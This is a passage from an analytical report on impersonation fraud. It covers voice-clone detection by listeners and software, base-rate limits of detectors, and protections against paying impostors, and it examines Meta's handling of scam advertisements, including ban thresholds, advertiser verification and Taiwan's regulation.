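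Routine activity theory would predict this, since people who spend more time where offenders look for targets meet more offenders. But 3% of the sample is only about 28 people, and far fewer Americans shopped online at the time. More importantly, the survey result is about attempts, many of which may have cost the recipient nothing.

*Telecommunication and cyber fraud victimization among Chinese college students* (Lin, Wu and Sun, 2025) compared attempts with losses among 1,037 students. Some online and telephone habits predicted whether students had been approached, but not whether they had lost money. Risky online behaviour, low self-control and students' views of whether effective formal guardians were present predicted losses better. Students are similar in age and mostly have little money, so the study can't show how age or wealth affects losses. It does help explain why tests of routine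 activity theory on individuals have given such mixed results, since a study may support the theory if it counts attempts but not if it counts losses.

If cheap generative models allow offenders to approach almost everyone, avoiding certain websites should protect people less, and their safety should depend more on how they respond when approached.

Paying once also makes a person more visible to other offenders. The Surrey man who lost £20,000 to a deepfake of Lewis said people contacted him almost daily, promising to recover his money.

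### Old age and savings

*Cyber‑enabled imposter scams against older adults in the United States* (Shapiro, 2025) applies a version of routine activity theory to three kinds of fraud. Shapiro argues that mental shortcuts and impaired cognitive, physical or psychosocial abilities can interfere with older people's decisions and make them more susceptible to fraud. *Bridging the Protection Gap* (Herrera, Van Sickle and Podhradsky, 2024) gives similar reasons, including isolation, and adds that older people are more desirable targets because they have accumulated more wealth and may be too ashamed to report a fraud. Its analysis uses hypothetical cases, so it can't show how much each factor matters.

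Greater wealth alone could explain much of the difference in losses between older and younger people. Suppose one in 1,000 people approached would pay, whatever their age, but the average payment is $5,000 at 30 and $50,000 at 70. Older people would lose ten times as much per person approached without being any easier to deceive. Offenders would have a reason to approach them more often, so there would be more older victims as well as larger losses. Official figures on losses by age combine the effects of wealth, how often offenders approach people, and how easily people are deceived.

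Researchers could show that age itself makes people easier to deceive only by comparing people of different ages who received the same approach and had similar amounts to lose. Shapiro's argument and the hypothetical cases cannot replace that comparison. Dementia can impair someone's judgement about money, but most older people do not have it, and younger people can also be lonely or desperate. Savings are an imperfect guide too, since Healey had only £5,000 and borrowed most of what he lost.

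The evidence that older people have more to lose is therefore stronger than the evidence that age itself makes them easier to deceive. This distinction affects how best to protect them. Shapiro recommends teaching older people to recognise impostors, which could help those who are unfamiliar with the fraud. Herrera and colleagues point out that someone with a failing memory may not remember the training, and recommend a support network. Such a network could also protect wealthy pensioners with excellent memories, if they consult it before paying.

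## Whether people and software can detect impersonation

Teaching people to recognise impostors helps only if impostors can be told apart from the people they imitate. Most research on this tests only the ability to tell synthetic speech from real speech. But someone who gets a call from a person claiming to be a minister needs to know whether the voice is synthetic, whether the caller is the minister, and whether the call is a fraud. The answers can differ, as four invented cases show.

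| Case | Is it synthetic? | Is it the person? | Is it a fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A presenter licenses a clone of her voice, which reads an advertisement | Yes | No, but she agreed to it | No |
| A fake trading site shows a real interview in which an investor praises cryptocurrency | No | Yes | Yes |
| A mimic telephones donors as a minister | No | No | Yes |
| A gang telephones donors with a clone of the minister's voice | Yes | No | Yes |

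Software that checks only for synthetic speech would flag the licensed advertisement, which harms nobody, and miss both the interview and the mimic. Face matching, which Meta uses to find celebrities in suspicious advertisements, helps identify who appears but can't show whether the celebrity agreed to appear.

### Recognising the speaker

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested whether listeners mistake a voice clone for the person it copies. They cloned the voices of 220 people, not chosen for fame, and played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners who did not know that some voices were synthetic. The listeners had to say whether both clips came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the median listener said yes in 83% of trials, compared with 100% for two real clips of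 one person and 11% for two people with similar voices.

Clones of public figures seem to do worse, but listeners also have trouble matching real recordings of them. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected judgements from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American celebrities. Listeners matched a clone to a real recording of the same celebrity 59% of the time. They matched two real recordings of the same celebrity only 69% of the time, perhaps because a person can sound quite different in two interviews. They also mistook two different celebrities for the same person 26% of the time.

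A fairer measure is how far a clone closes the gap between a stranger's voice and the real one. Tang and Groh's clones closed 77% of it (33 of 43 percentage points), and Barrington and colleagues' clones closed 81% (72 of 89). By this measure the clones were about equally convincing, though the comparison is rough because one study gives averages and the other medians.

Some evidence suggests that people can't rely on knowing a voice to detect a clone of it. These listeners could name the celebrity in only about a fifth of trials, so a devoted fan might do better. But *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who heard a clone of the voice of a professor they knew recognised it as a clone in only 37% of cases.

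Forensic experts can also mistake cloned voices for real ones. To help a court identify a speaker, an examiner compares the recording with a genuine one and reports a likelihood ratio. This is how many times more probable the evidence is if both recordings come from the same speaker than if they come from different speakers. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) gave a practising examiner 20 Czech recordings of public figures. The examiner assigned the four genuine recordings ratios between 3.1 and 388. Two of the four full clones from a modern commercial system received 14.9 and 32.7, and the examiner flagged neither as synthetic, despite instructions to consider the possibility.

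The ratio measures resemblance, and a good clone resembles the speaker. Four clones are too few to show how often this would happen in real cases, but they show that a synthetic recording can yield strong evidence of identity. Even without clones, a voice is weaker proof of identity than people tend to assume. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Voiceprint Fallacy* that comparing voices to fingerprints is misleading, because a voice changes with the speaker's health and mood and with recording conditions.

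### Recognising synthetic speech

Knowing that some voices are fake does not help listeners much. Barrington and colleagues played single clips to another 300 people and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found even less difference. Their 50 listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Another group heard the same real recordings mixed with AI voices that copied nobody in particular and were easier to spot, and judged 81% of the real voices to be human. People who expect convincing fakes therefore seem to doubt real voices more.

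Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 players judged fake speech from 138 systems alongside real recordings. Players spotted 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021, but they accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong interpret this as growing distrust of real speech, but some of the real recordings came from newer collections and may also have been harder to judge. Players spotted only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial systems, which an offender can easily buy access to.

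The worst result comes from *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), a study of scam calls. It asked 22 Americans to judge 16 excerpts, half read by people and half by generic AI voices. They were right 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, but the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. Someone who answered "unsure" for one excerpt in five and guessed the rest would score 40% on average. A separate measure of how well participants told the two kinds of voice apart was close to zero, so they were probably guessing rather than consistently mistaking each kind for the other.

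Participants often took an "um" or a pause as a sign of a human speaker, but the researchers had written these into the scripts for both kinds of voice. Nearly half the participants were "very confident" in at least five of their answers. All 16 excerpts were scams, so correctly recognising a human voice did not make a listener any safer.

Expertise made people more aware of their limits, but only somewhat more accurate. Malinka and colleagues also had two forensic examiners listen without their usual tools. In full clones from the modern system, they detected 65% of English sentences and 63% of Czech ones. In Czech, one examiner missed 12 of 16 cloned sentences, while the other caught all 16 but also judged 11 of 16 genuine sentences to be synthetic. Together they made 46 errors on the Czech recordings, none with high confidence.

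Training has helped people little, if at all. According to *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain activity but did not help them tell AI voices from real ones. Müller and Choong's players, who saw the right answer after every clip, improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after 15 rounds.

Barrington and colleagues suggest asking open-ended questions to keep the caller talking, because their listeners judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. This could expose a system that handles conversation badly. It would work less well against a fluent person using voice conversion, who can answer any question an ordinary caller could.

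Real victims also have less reason to be suspicious than study participants, who know that some of the voices are fake and have nothing to do but listen. A victim is also thinking about the kidnapped journalist or the urgent transfer.

### Software outside the laboratory

Software can do much better than people. In Müller and Choong's game, a detector they had developed classified 94.5% of the clips correctly. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on fakes from two newer families of speech systems, which was still well above the players' accuracy. Müller is also affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells synthetic speech. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that synthetic speech can sometimes deceive listeners but is not yet undetectable by software.

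Detectors make more errors on recordings unlike those used to develop them. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an error rate of 0.34% for a standard detector on a laboratory collection. The rate was 8.28% on speech gathered from public sources, and rose to 25.13% when that speech was heavily compressed to reduce file size. Light compression made little difference. The paper also reports that one training method leads detectors to associate traces of compression with fakes, which could cause false alarms on genuine compressed speech.

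Telephone calls combine several of these problems, because a phone line compresses speech and removes its highest and lowest frequencies. The company Podonos runs a public test of detectors on 4,524 clips and has made versions that imitate landline, mobile and internet calls. As of November 2026, nobody had published results on those versions, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper promoting one company's detector. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) uses an older public test with seven channel conditions, including the telephone network, but its fakes were made by systems older than today's voice cloners. A high score on clean recordings is therefore weak evidence that a detector would work on a phone call.

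Malinka and colleagues recommend that examiners rely on a detector's score only after testing the detector in conditions like those of the case, including the language and recording channel. Otherwise, they recommend reporting that the finding on the recording's origin is inconclusive. A court can accept an inconclusive finding, but a person on the phone with someone claiming to be a minister still has to decide what to do. Barrington and colleagues point out that most detection software works on finished recordings, and monitoring live calls would raise privacy concerns.

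### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector would mostly raise false alarms if few calls are cloned-voice scams. Suppose 100 of every million calls are such scams, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other calls. For every million calls, it would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct, even though it would classify about 99% of all calls correctly.

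For half its alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine call in 10,500. If its error rates were as high as those measured on heavily compressed speech, it would miss a quarter of the scams and flag a quarter of the genuine calls. It would then catch 75 scams and wrongly flag about 250,000 genuine calls.

Legitimate uses of synthetic voices, such as appointment reminders for patients, would add to the false alarms. If 1% of legitimate calls used a synthetic voice, the original detector would correctly identify about 9,500 of them as synthetic. Treating these detections as fraud warnings would nearly double the total number of false alarms.

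In the original example, an alarm still raises the chance that a call is a cloned-voice scam from one in 10,000 to about one in 106. That justifies a quick check but not cutting off the caller. A platform like Meta faces a similar trade-off when it decides how certain it must be before banning an advertiser.

The same detector is far more useful if it runs only on calls that include a request for money or a security code. Suppose that 10,000 of the million calls include such a request, and that all 100 scams are among them. The detector would then raise 95 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about half of its alarms would be correct.

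### Provenance labels and warnings about requests

Software can read a label that records where a recording or image came from, instead of looking for signs of forgery. The label can be a signed record attached to the file or a watermark, a hidden signal that a speech generator adds to its output. A watermark can identify synthetic speech reliably if it survives copying and compression. But a missing watermark would not show that a voice was real because, as Barrington and colleagues note, scammers could switch to a generator that does not add one.

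Labels mainly indicate whether something is synthetic or altered. The presenter's licensed advertisement would therefore carry an AI label. The interview on the fake trading site might carry an accurate label identifying it as a broadcaster's recording, which could make the fraud more convincing.

It is also uncertain how people respond to labels. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings they thought were synthetic. Provenance labels had no overall effect on their accuracy. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites guidance from the US standards agency NIST that incomplete or falsified provenance information can make people distrust authentic content more than no label would. Labels may be more useful to a platform or newsroom, which can check the signed record and trace the original, than to a fan deciding whether to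 trust a video.

A warning could instead depend on what the caller asks for. Software on the phone could transcribe the conversation and warn the owner if the caller wanted a security code or an urgent transfer to a new account. This is a much more direct test for fraud, and it would work equally well against a cloned voice and a human mimic. The software would still make mistakes, since a real daughter stranded abroad might also need money urgently.

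People also have to be willing to let software listen to their calls. Apps that process calls on the phone itself keep the conversation away from the software company, but that may not be enough to reassure people. The title of a paper on such apps, cited by Bhatti and colleagues, quotes a user who felt "wiretapped" despite knowing that the data stayed on the phone.

Long frauds are harder for software to detect. Ashraf notes that popular safety filters flagged none of the conversations in the WhatsApp trial by Gressel and colleagues. Most messages in a false romance are probably harmless on their own, and the offender can wait months before asking for anything. A warning triggered by the first request for money would come after the victim already trusts the impersonator.

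### Checking through a second channel

Relatives or colleagues can avoid having to judge the voice by agreeing on a code word in advance, which a caller has to give before anyone sends money. This fails if someone forgets the word, reveals it to the caller or is too frightened to ask for it. It also doesn't work for a singer with a million followers, because an impersonator could be one of them and learn the word.

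The other check, which the FBI recommends, is to call back on a number found independently. It relies on a second channel that the offender probably doesn't control. At Fideuram, by contrast, every apparent confirmation came from the gang.

Ashraf predicts that as calling back becomes normal, offenders will try to intercept the calls or answer them with cloned voices. Nobody has yet tested this. Intercepting a call to a number the victim chose would require access to the phone network or the other person's phone, which is much harder than cloning a voice. Calling back is more likely to fail because the victim never makes the call, since the supposed minister has demanded secrecy or the supposed boss is waiting on the line.

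### Protecting the decision to pay

Ashraf concludes that protection should focus on the victim's decision rather than on detecting synthetic media. However convincing the impostor is, the fraud fails if the victim does not send the money or hand over the data. Offenders use urgency, authority and secrecy to give victims less time to check, so a defence should restore that time. Ashraf proposes a routine called "Calm, Check, Confirm", which centres on pausing before acting, but has not tested whether it reduces losses.

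One of Ashraf's reasons is that people identify deepfakes correctly only about 55.5% of the time. That figure covers several kinds of media and understates how well people do with voices, since many voice studies find accuracy between 60% and 80%. The base-rate example gives a better reason. Far fewer conversations end in a request for money than begin with an unfamiliar voice, so checking when money is requested interrupts fewer honest people. This check also covers the genuine interview and the human mimic, which a detector of synthetic speech would miss.

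This approach works only if someone can confirm the request, and a fan has no number to call. She could write to the star's agent, who may never reply, or to an account that looks official but belongs to another impostor.

In some celebrity impersonation frauds, a viewer can check who would receive the money instead of whether the video is real. If Martin Lewis seems to recommend an investment, she can look up the firm in the financial regulator's register and contact it using the details given there. If a singer seems to be raising money for a hospital, she can donate through the hospital's own website. The safety of these payments doesn't depend on whether the video is real.

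Fans can't check a false romance this way, because the money is supposedly for someone's private problem. The best available rule is probably to refuse any private request for money from a celebrity unless someone independent can confirm it. Fans who followed this rule would rarely refuse a genuine request, because real celebrities rarely need their help with personal expenses.

But a victim may have to follow the rule after months of affection from the offender. The French woman who paid the fake Brad Pitt had doubts, and her daughter had warned her. Once a victim trusts only the people the offender has introduced, a pause helps mainly if it gives someone else, such as a bank that delays the payment, time to intervene.

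## Whether platforms act as capable guardians

A platform can step in earlier than a bank or a relative, because it receives a false endorsement before anyone sees it. A bank can step in only when the victim tries to pay, and a relative only if they find out. To be a capable guardian, a platform needs both the means to prevent the fraud and a reason to use them. A small forum may want to prevent fraud but employ nobody to look for it, while a large advertising company may have excellent detection software but lose revenue whenever it acts on the results.

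Most of the evidence concerns Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In November and December 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters published a series of articles about Meta's internal documents. The Pulitzer Prizes honoured the series and reprint it online. The documents suggest that Meta was able to prevent more fraud than it had an incentive to prevent.

### How a platform brings offender and victim together

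A person opens a Facebook account by supplying a name, a date of birth, and an email address or telephone number. Unless Meta checks these details, it doesn't know who its customer is, and a banned advertiser can come back under another name.

Advertisers then compete for space in an automated auction, but before the bidding, Meta's software estimates the chance that each advertiser is committing fraud. The advertiser chooses which countries to reach, and the software picks individual viewers according to their interests. Because it treats clicks as a sign of interest, people who click on one scam advertisement are likely to see more of them. The platform thus does some of the filtering that the Nigerian email scammers needed an absurd story to do.

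The platform may also help to make the advertisement. To test this, Horwitz paid agencies $30 or less per account for access to Meta's advertising system and promoted an investment that supposedly returned 10% a week. Meta's software offered ten variants with new pictures, including AI-generated people, and new text, such as a question about living "paycheck to paycheck". Horwitz declined them, and the original advertisements reached more than 20,000 people and brought over three dozen enquiries. If Horwitz spent the planned $300, each enquiry cost about $8 at most, less than half the price of a lead in the illustrative campaign.

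Users can report what the software misses. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. The staff hoped to reduce that share to 75%.

Someone took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. She warned her friends, and dozens of them reported the account. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports, but the account was still up a month later, when a former army officer who had trusted her reputation told her he had lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues also lost money before Meta took the account offline. The recruiter and her friends were alert guardians, but only the platform could close the account. Meta declined to comment on the case.

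### Meta's estimates and its replies

The table sets the main findings in the documents beside the replies of Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone.

| Finding | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Users saw an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud | The documents give a selective view, and user reports of scam advertisements fell 58% in 18 months |
| Meta projected that 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, about $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate advertisements |
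| Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud | In general, Meta fights fraud "aggressively" because neither users nor honest advertisers want it |
| Likely fraudsters below that level paid higher advertising prices | This makes suspects less competitive, and in tests both scam reports and revenue fell, revenue only slightly |
| In early 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not take actions that cost over 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million in six months | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
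| Staff found $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam advertisements from an account in the name of Canada's prime minister, which Meta's policies would not have flagged | Meta removed the advertisements for other reasons |

The 10% figure is a poor measure of fraud because it includes illegal gambling and banned goods. Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, told an advertising conference that "real scams" might have brought in 3–4% of revenue in 2024, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). That is $4.9–6.6 billion of Meta's $164.5 billion revenue. A separate internal document gives annual revenue from "higher risk" scam advertisements as about $7 billion. Meta and its critics therefore disagree less about the amount than the argument over the 10% figure suggests.

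These estimates also put the price of reaching victims at roughly $1.28 per thousand showings ($7 billion a year for 15 billion showings a day). The affiliates in "Scam Empire" received about $1,000 for each person who made a first deposit. That would pay for around 780,000 showings, so a false endorsement can make money even if almost everyone scrolls past it.

The account in the Canadian prime minister's name exposed a gap in the rules that better detection would not have closed. Police in Singapore found a similar problem when they sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at users there. Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies and that the rest violated only the spirit of those policies. The scams it left alone included job advertisements from entities posing as large technology companies. Meta writes these policies and could have changed them.

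Public figures did get more attention than most victims. In 2022, when Meta classed scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem, it told staff to concentrate on fraudsters posing as celebrities and major brands. Impersonation could upset public figures and advertisers, and Meta would lose engagement and revenue if they left. Meta therefore had a stronger commercial reason to protect the people being impersonated than the fans who were defrauded. Even its protection of impersonated people was unreliable. By early 2023, Meta had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. Stone said that the company had since greatly expanded its staff working on scam advertising.

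### What the 95% threshold implies

Any rule for banning suspects involves a trade-off between two mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that an advertiser is a fraudster, *W* the cost of wrongly banning an honest advertiser, and *M* the cost of missing a fraudster. A ban is worthwhile when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *M*). If the threshold is 95%, then *W*/(*W* + *M*) = 0.95, and *W* is 19 times *M*. The rule gives one wrongful ban the same weight as 19 missed frauds. Faced with 1,000 advertisers who each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, Meta would have banned none of them, although about 900 would have been fraudsters.

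Meta's high threshold doesn't necessarily mean that it cared a great deal about honest advertisers, because a high threshold can result from a low *M* as easily as from a high *W*. The formula counts only costs to Meta, which loses some goodwill when it misses a fraudster but also earns money from the fraudster's advertising. If victims' losses counted in full, the threshold would probably be much lower. For example, if a wrongful ban costs an honest business $2,000 in lost sales and a missed fraudster takes $20,000 from victims, the threshold would be about 9%.

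The higher prices Meta charged suspects complicate the calculation, because its alternative to a ban was a penalty rather than no action. If the penalty prevented half the harm, and we ignore its cost to honest advertisers, the implied weight would fall from 19 to 9.5. Such a penalty can also hurt offenders badly, since doubling advertising prices in the illustrative campaign would add more to their costs than cheap models save. But the platform still earns money from suspected fraud, and under the policy Meta sold fewer scam advertisements but earned more from each.

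Meta also allowed bigger advertisers more fraud flags before blocking them. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 without being blocked. Wrongly banning a large account loses more revenue, but a large fraudulent account also reaches more victims. If both harms grow in proportion to spending, the threshold should be the same for every advertiser.

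A platform can respond to suspicion with something milder than a ban, such as a request for identity documents. One verification company quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. If a $20 check stopped only a quarter of fraudsters, and each would otherwise have taken $20,000, it would be worth checking anyone with more than a 0.4% chance of being a fraudster. On those assumptions, a platform where one new advertiser in 200 was fraudulent should check them all.

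### A short crackdown on advertisers in China

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers is good evidence that it could have prevented more fraud. China blocks Facebook but lets Chinese companies advertise on it to foreigners, and Meta sells most of this advertising through 11 large agencies. These ads brought in more than $18 billion in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of the money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

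Meta set up a special team, and the banned share fell from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. After what one document called "follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had not ordered it disbanded but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. The figures cover more than fraud, but the halving within six months strongly suggests that Meta could have done more before then.

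Concern about losing revenue explains much of the hesitation. In May 2025, Meta staff examined 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million of banned advertisements in a month. One employee, asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled the accounts, replied that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for only $2.8 million, and expected even that revenue to return through other accounts. Stone said that the numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

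The expected punishment was also low. Meta anticipated regulatory penalties of up to $1 billion, but every six months it earned $3.5 billion from scam advertisements that carried a higher legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to come from a public figure or consumer brand. If the 0.15% limit had been binding, the vetting team could have blocked scam advertisements worth less than 4% of that $3.5 billion, and any honest advertisements it blocked by mistake would have counted towards the limit.

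### Advertiser verification

Advertiser verification requires advertisers to pass an identity check before their advertisements run. The last article in the Reuters series, carried by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, covered Meta's resistance to making this check universal. Meta's staff thought universal verification would reduce scams and that the company could introduce it in any country in under six weeks. They also estimated that it would cost about $2 billion to implement and up to 4.8% of revenue, or $7.9 billion a year at the 2024 level. Meta decided to accept universal verification only where the law required it. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall regulation, and said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools.

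An identity check doesn't stop a determined offender. Consultants whom Meta hired to study the Chinese market reported that fraudsters used stolen or fake accounts and generated false documents with AI in case Meta tried to verify them. Workers in the scam compounds could buy a social media profile with someone's identity documents for $70 to $100, which adds little to the cost of a $10,000 advertising campaign.

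How much verification raises an offender's costs depends on how soon the platform bans the account. If a verified account costs $100 and lasts until the offender has spent $10,000 on advertising, verification adds 1% to the cost of advertising. If Meta bans the account after $100 of spending, verification doubles that cost. Without verification, the offender can replace a banned account for almost nothing, however quickly Meta acts. Verification and fast removal therefore raise an offender's costs far more together than either does alone.

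Meta has since moved towards wider verification. Meta (2026) announced in March that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The figure for 2024 was 55%. The remaining 10% is supposed to come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. In some places Meta asks for more than proof of identity. Under its *Verification and transparency requirements for advertisers targeting users in India* (2025), companies advertising investments there must give their registration with the securities regulator or, if exempt, verify themselves another way.

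Progress looks slower when measured by the number of advertisers. Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) quotes Meta's policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan as saying in November 2026 that 50% of "our advertisers" were verified. Those advertisers could account for a much higher share of revenue, because the biggest advertisers spend the most and Meta may have verified them first. But fraudsters can do a lot of damage on a small budget. Meta's total revenue passed $200 billion in 2025, so the unverified 10% of revenue would be worth around $20 billion, almost three times what the company was earning from "higher risk" scam advertisements. The headline percentage matters less than whether the remaining advertisers really are legitimate small businesses, such as ice cream shops.

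### Taiwan's natural experiment

Taiwan provided a natural experiment, a change that affects some places and not others without a researcher arranging it. After fraudulent investment advertisements rose sharply, it passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for and received more time, but did not satisfy the regulators, who demanded verification of every advertiser in 2024. According to Meta's staff, the regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement.

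The $180,000 fine changed Meta's calculation. At $1.28 per thousand showings, Meta would have to show an advertisement about 140 million times to earn that much, or six times to every person in Taiwan. If missing a fraudster costs $180,000, a 95% threshold makes sense only if losing an honest advertiser costs $3.4 million. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan and that it would be cheaper to leave. Meta hurried to verify its advertisers instead. It paid only about $590,000 in fines in 2025, for four violations, so it was responding mainly to the threat of fines rather than to those it paid.

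Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation had reduced investment scam advertisements by 96% and identity impersonation by 94% over the previous year. In Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore, which also required verification, scam advertisements immediately fell by at most 29%.

The ministry counted two kinds of fraud that it had targeted, while Meta's figure covers scam advertisements in general. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification, but Taiwan also scanned advertisements with its own AI system, opened a portal for public reports and worked with companies to detect scams. If verification had removed 29% of investment scam advertisements, those other measures would have had to remove about 94% of the rest to match the ministry's figure. That is a large share, but it is possible if the threat of fines also made Meta act faster on the ministry's reports.

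Both sides also had an interest in the result. The ministry was describing its own policy, and a small effect supported Meta's case against universal verification, although Meta's staff wrote their figure for internal use. Another analysis by Meta's staff found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. The difference is clear, but it also means that many verified advertisers broke the rules.

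Counts of scam advertisements can also fall faster than the fraud does. In Japan, regulators tested Meta by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on its platforms. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. Eventually they found none for four days. Stone said this was not misleading, because an advertisement deleted from the library also disappears from the platform. The deletions protected some people, but a search for a famous presenter would have found no scams while advertisements using less searched names kept running. Japan did not introduce the verification rules that Meta had feared. Nobody has shown that such deletions affected Taiwan's figures, but the possibility is a reason to prefer counts that the platform cannot anticipate, such as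 victims' reports to the police.

### Where the blocked advertisements went

Many fraudulent advertisers target several countries at once. When Taiwan's rules blocked an unverified advertiser, Meta's software showed the same advertisements more often in the advertiser's other target countries. Meta staff wrote that revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move too.

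Displacement usually requires some effort from the offender. The call centres in "Scam Empire" had to find Canadian and Spanish victims after deciding to avoid Americans. In this case the auction moved the money automatically, and the offender may not have noticed. The platform also recovered much of the income it would have lost, so it had less reason to stop the advertiser altogether.

Displacement also makes the natural experiment harder to interpret. Suppose Taiwan and a neighbour each have 100 scam advertisements, and verification blocks 29 in Taiwan, all of which reappear in the neighbour. Taiwan now has 71 and its neighbour 129. A researcher comparing the two would find 45% fewer in Taiwan, although the total is still 200.

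The documents don't give the share of blocked advertising that moved to other countries. False endorsements may move less easily than other scams, because a Taiwanese presenter's face means little to a viewer in Brazil, but replacing one celebrity with another now costs almost nothing. Meta's staff concluded that only global enforcement would stop offenders from shifting the harm, and warned that countries receiving the displaced advertisements were likely to crack down in turn. Meta considered announcing universal verification voluntarily in 2025, but postponed the announcement and then cancelled it.

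Horwitz's test advertisements are a small example of the same pattern. Meta's system allowed Horwitz to aim them at the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil, but not at Taiwan or Singapore.

### Matching the faces of public figures

Face matching checks the advertisement rather than the advertiser's identity. Software compares a face in a suspicious advertisement with reference pictures of a public figure, so the platform can look for false endorsements without waiting for the celebrity or a fan to complain. This is especially useful when the celebrity never sees the advertisement, as in Ben Fogle's case.

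Expanding the technology more than doubled the number of fraudulent advertisements that Meta detected and removed in tests, according to PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis*. This is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how many Meta had been missing. Doubling the detection rate would still leave 80% undetected if Meta previously caught 10%, but only 20% if it previously caught 40%. The result also doesn't show how many genuine endorsements the software flagged by mistake.

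In February 2024, Singapore's police reported that more than 90% of the country's social media fraud victims had been deceived through Facebook or Instagram. In late 2025, its home affairs ministry told Reuters that it would broaden its verification measures for Meta, some of which require facial recognition to prevent the impersonation of public figures. The ministry had also asked Meta for a formal explanation and said it would take enforcement action if Meta had broken the law.

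Face matching protects only people whose reference pictures the platform holds, so a film star is likely to benefit before a local official does. It can't detect an invented expert or a romance scam conducted mainly through written messages. Meta also uses AI to check profiles for other signs of impersonation, such as a misleading biography or fake enthusiasm from supposed fans. On Messenger, it warns some users when a chat with a new contact resembles a common scam and asks whether they want to share recent messages for an AI review. Asking for consent respects their privacy, but a fan who believes she is writing to Brad Pitt may well decline.

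Private messages matter because a lot of fraud never involves an advertisement. Meta's staff estimated that its users encountered 22 billion scam attempts a day outside paid advertising, more than the 15 billion in advertisements. In 2022, they found a network of at least 100,000 accounts posing as American soldiers in war zones, which sent millions of messages a week to charm people out of their money. Advertiser verification would not have applied to these accounts. Meta earned nothing directly from them, so lost advertising revenue can't explain why it ignored so many reports of fraudulent messages. A shortage of staff and computing power is a likelier reason. Around that time, Meta was putting so much into virtual reality and AI that it restricted the safety teams' use of its computers.

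### How other platforms compare

Google began phasing in verification for all advertisers in 2020, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe* reports that more than 98% of advertisements seen in the European Union come from verified advertisers. It also describes how Google checks financial advertisers against the official registers of authorised firms. A careful viewer could do the same, but Google can do it once for everyone. Checking the registers also addresses the fraud more directly than checking identity, since a real person with a valid passport may have no licence to sell investments.

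In April 2025, Meta's staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. The consultants who studied Chinese advertising reported that Google required thorough identity checks and that TikTok was "stricter" than Meta. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, more than twice the share of all other social platforms combined. Part of that gap must be due to Meta's enormous number of users.

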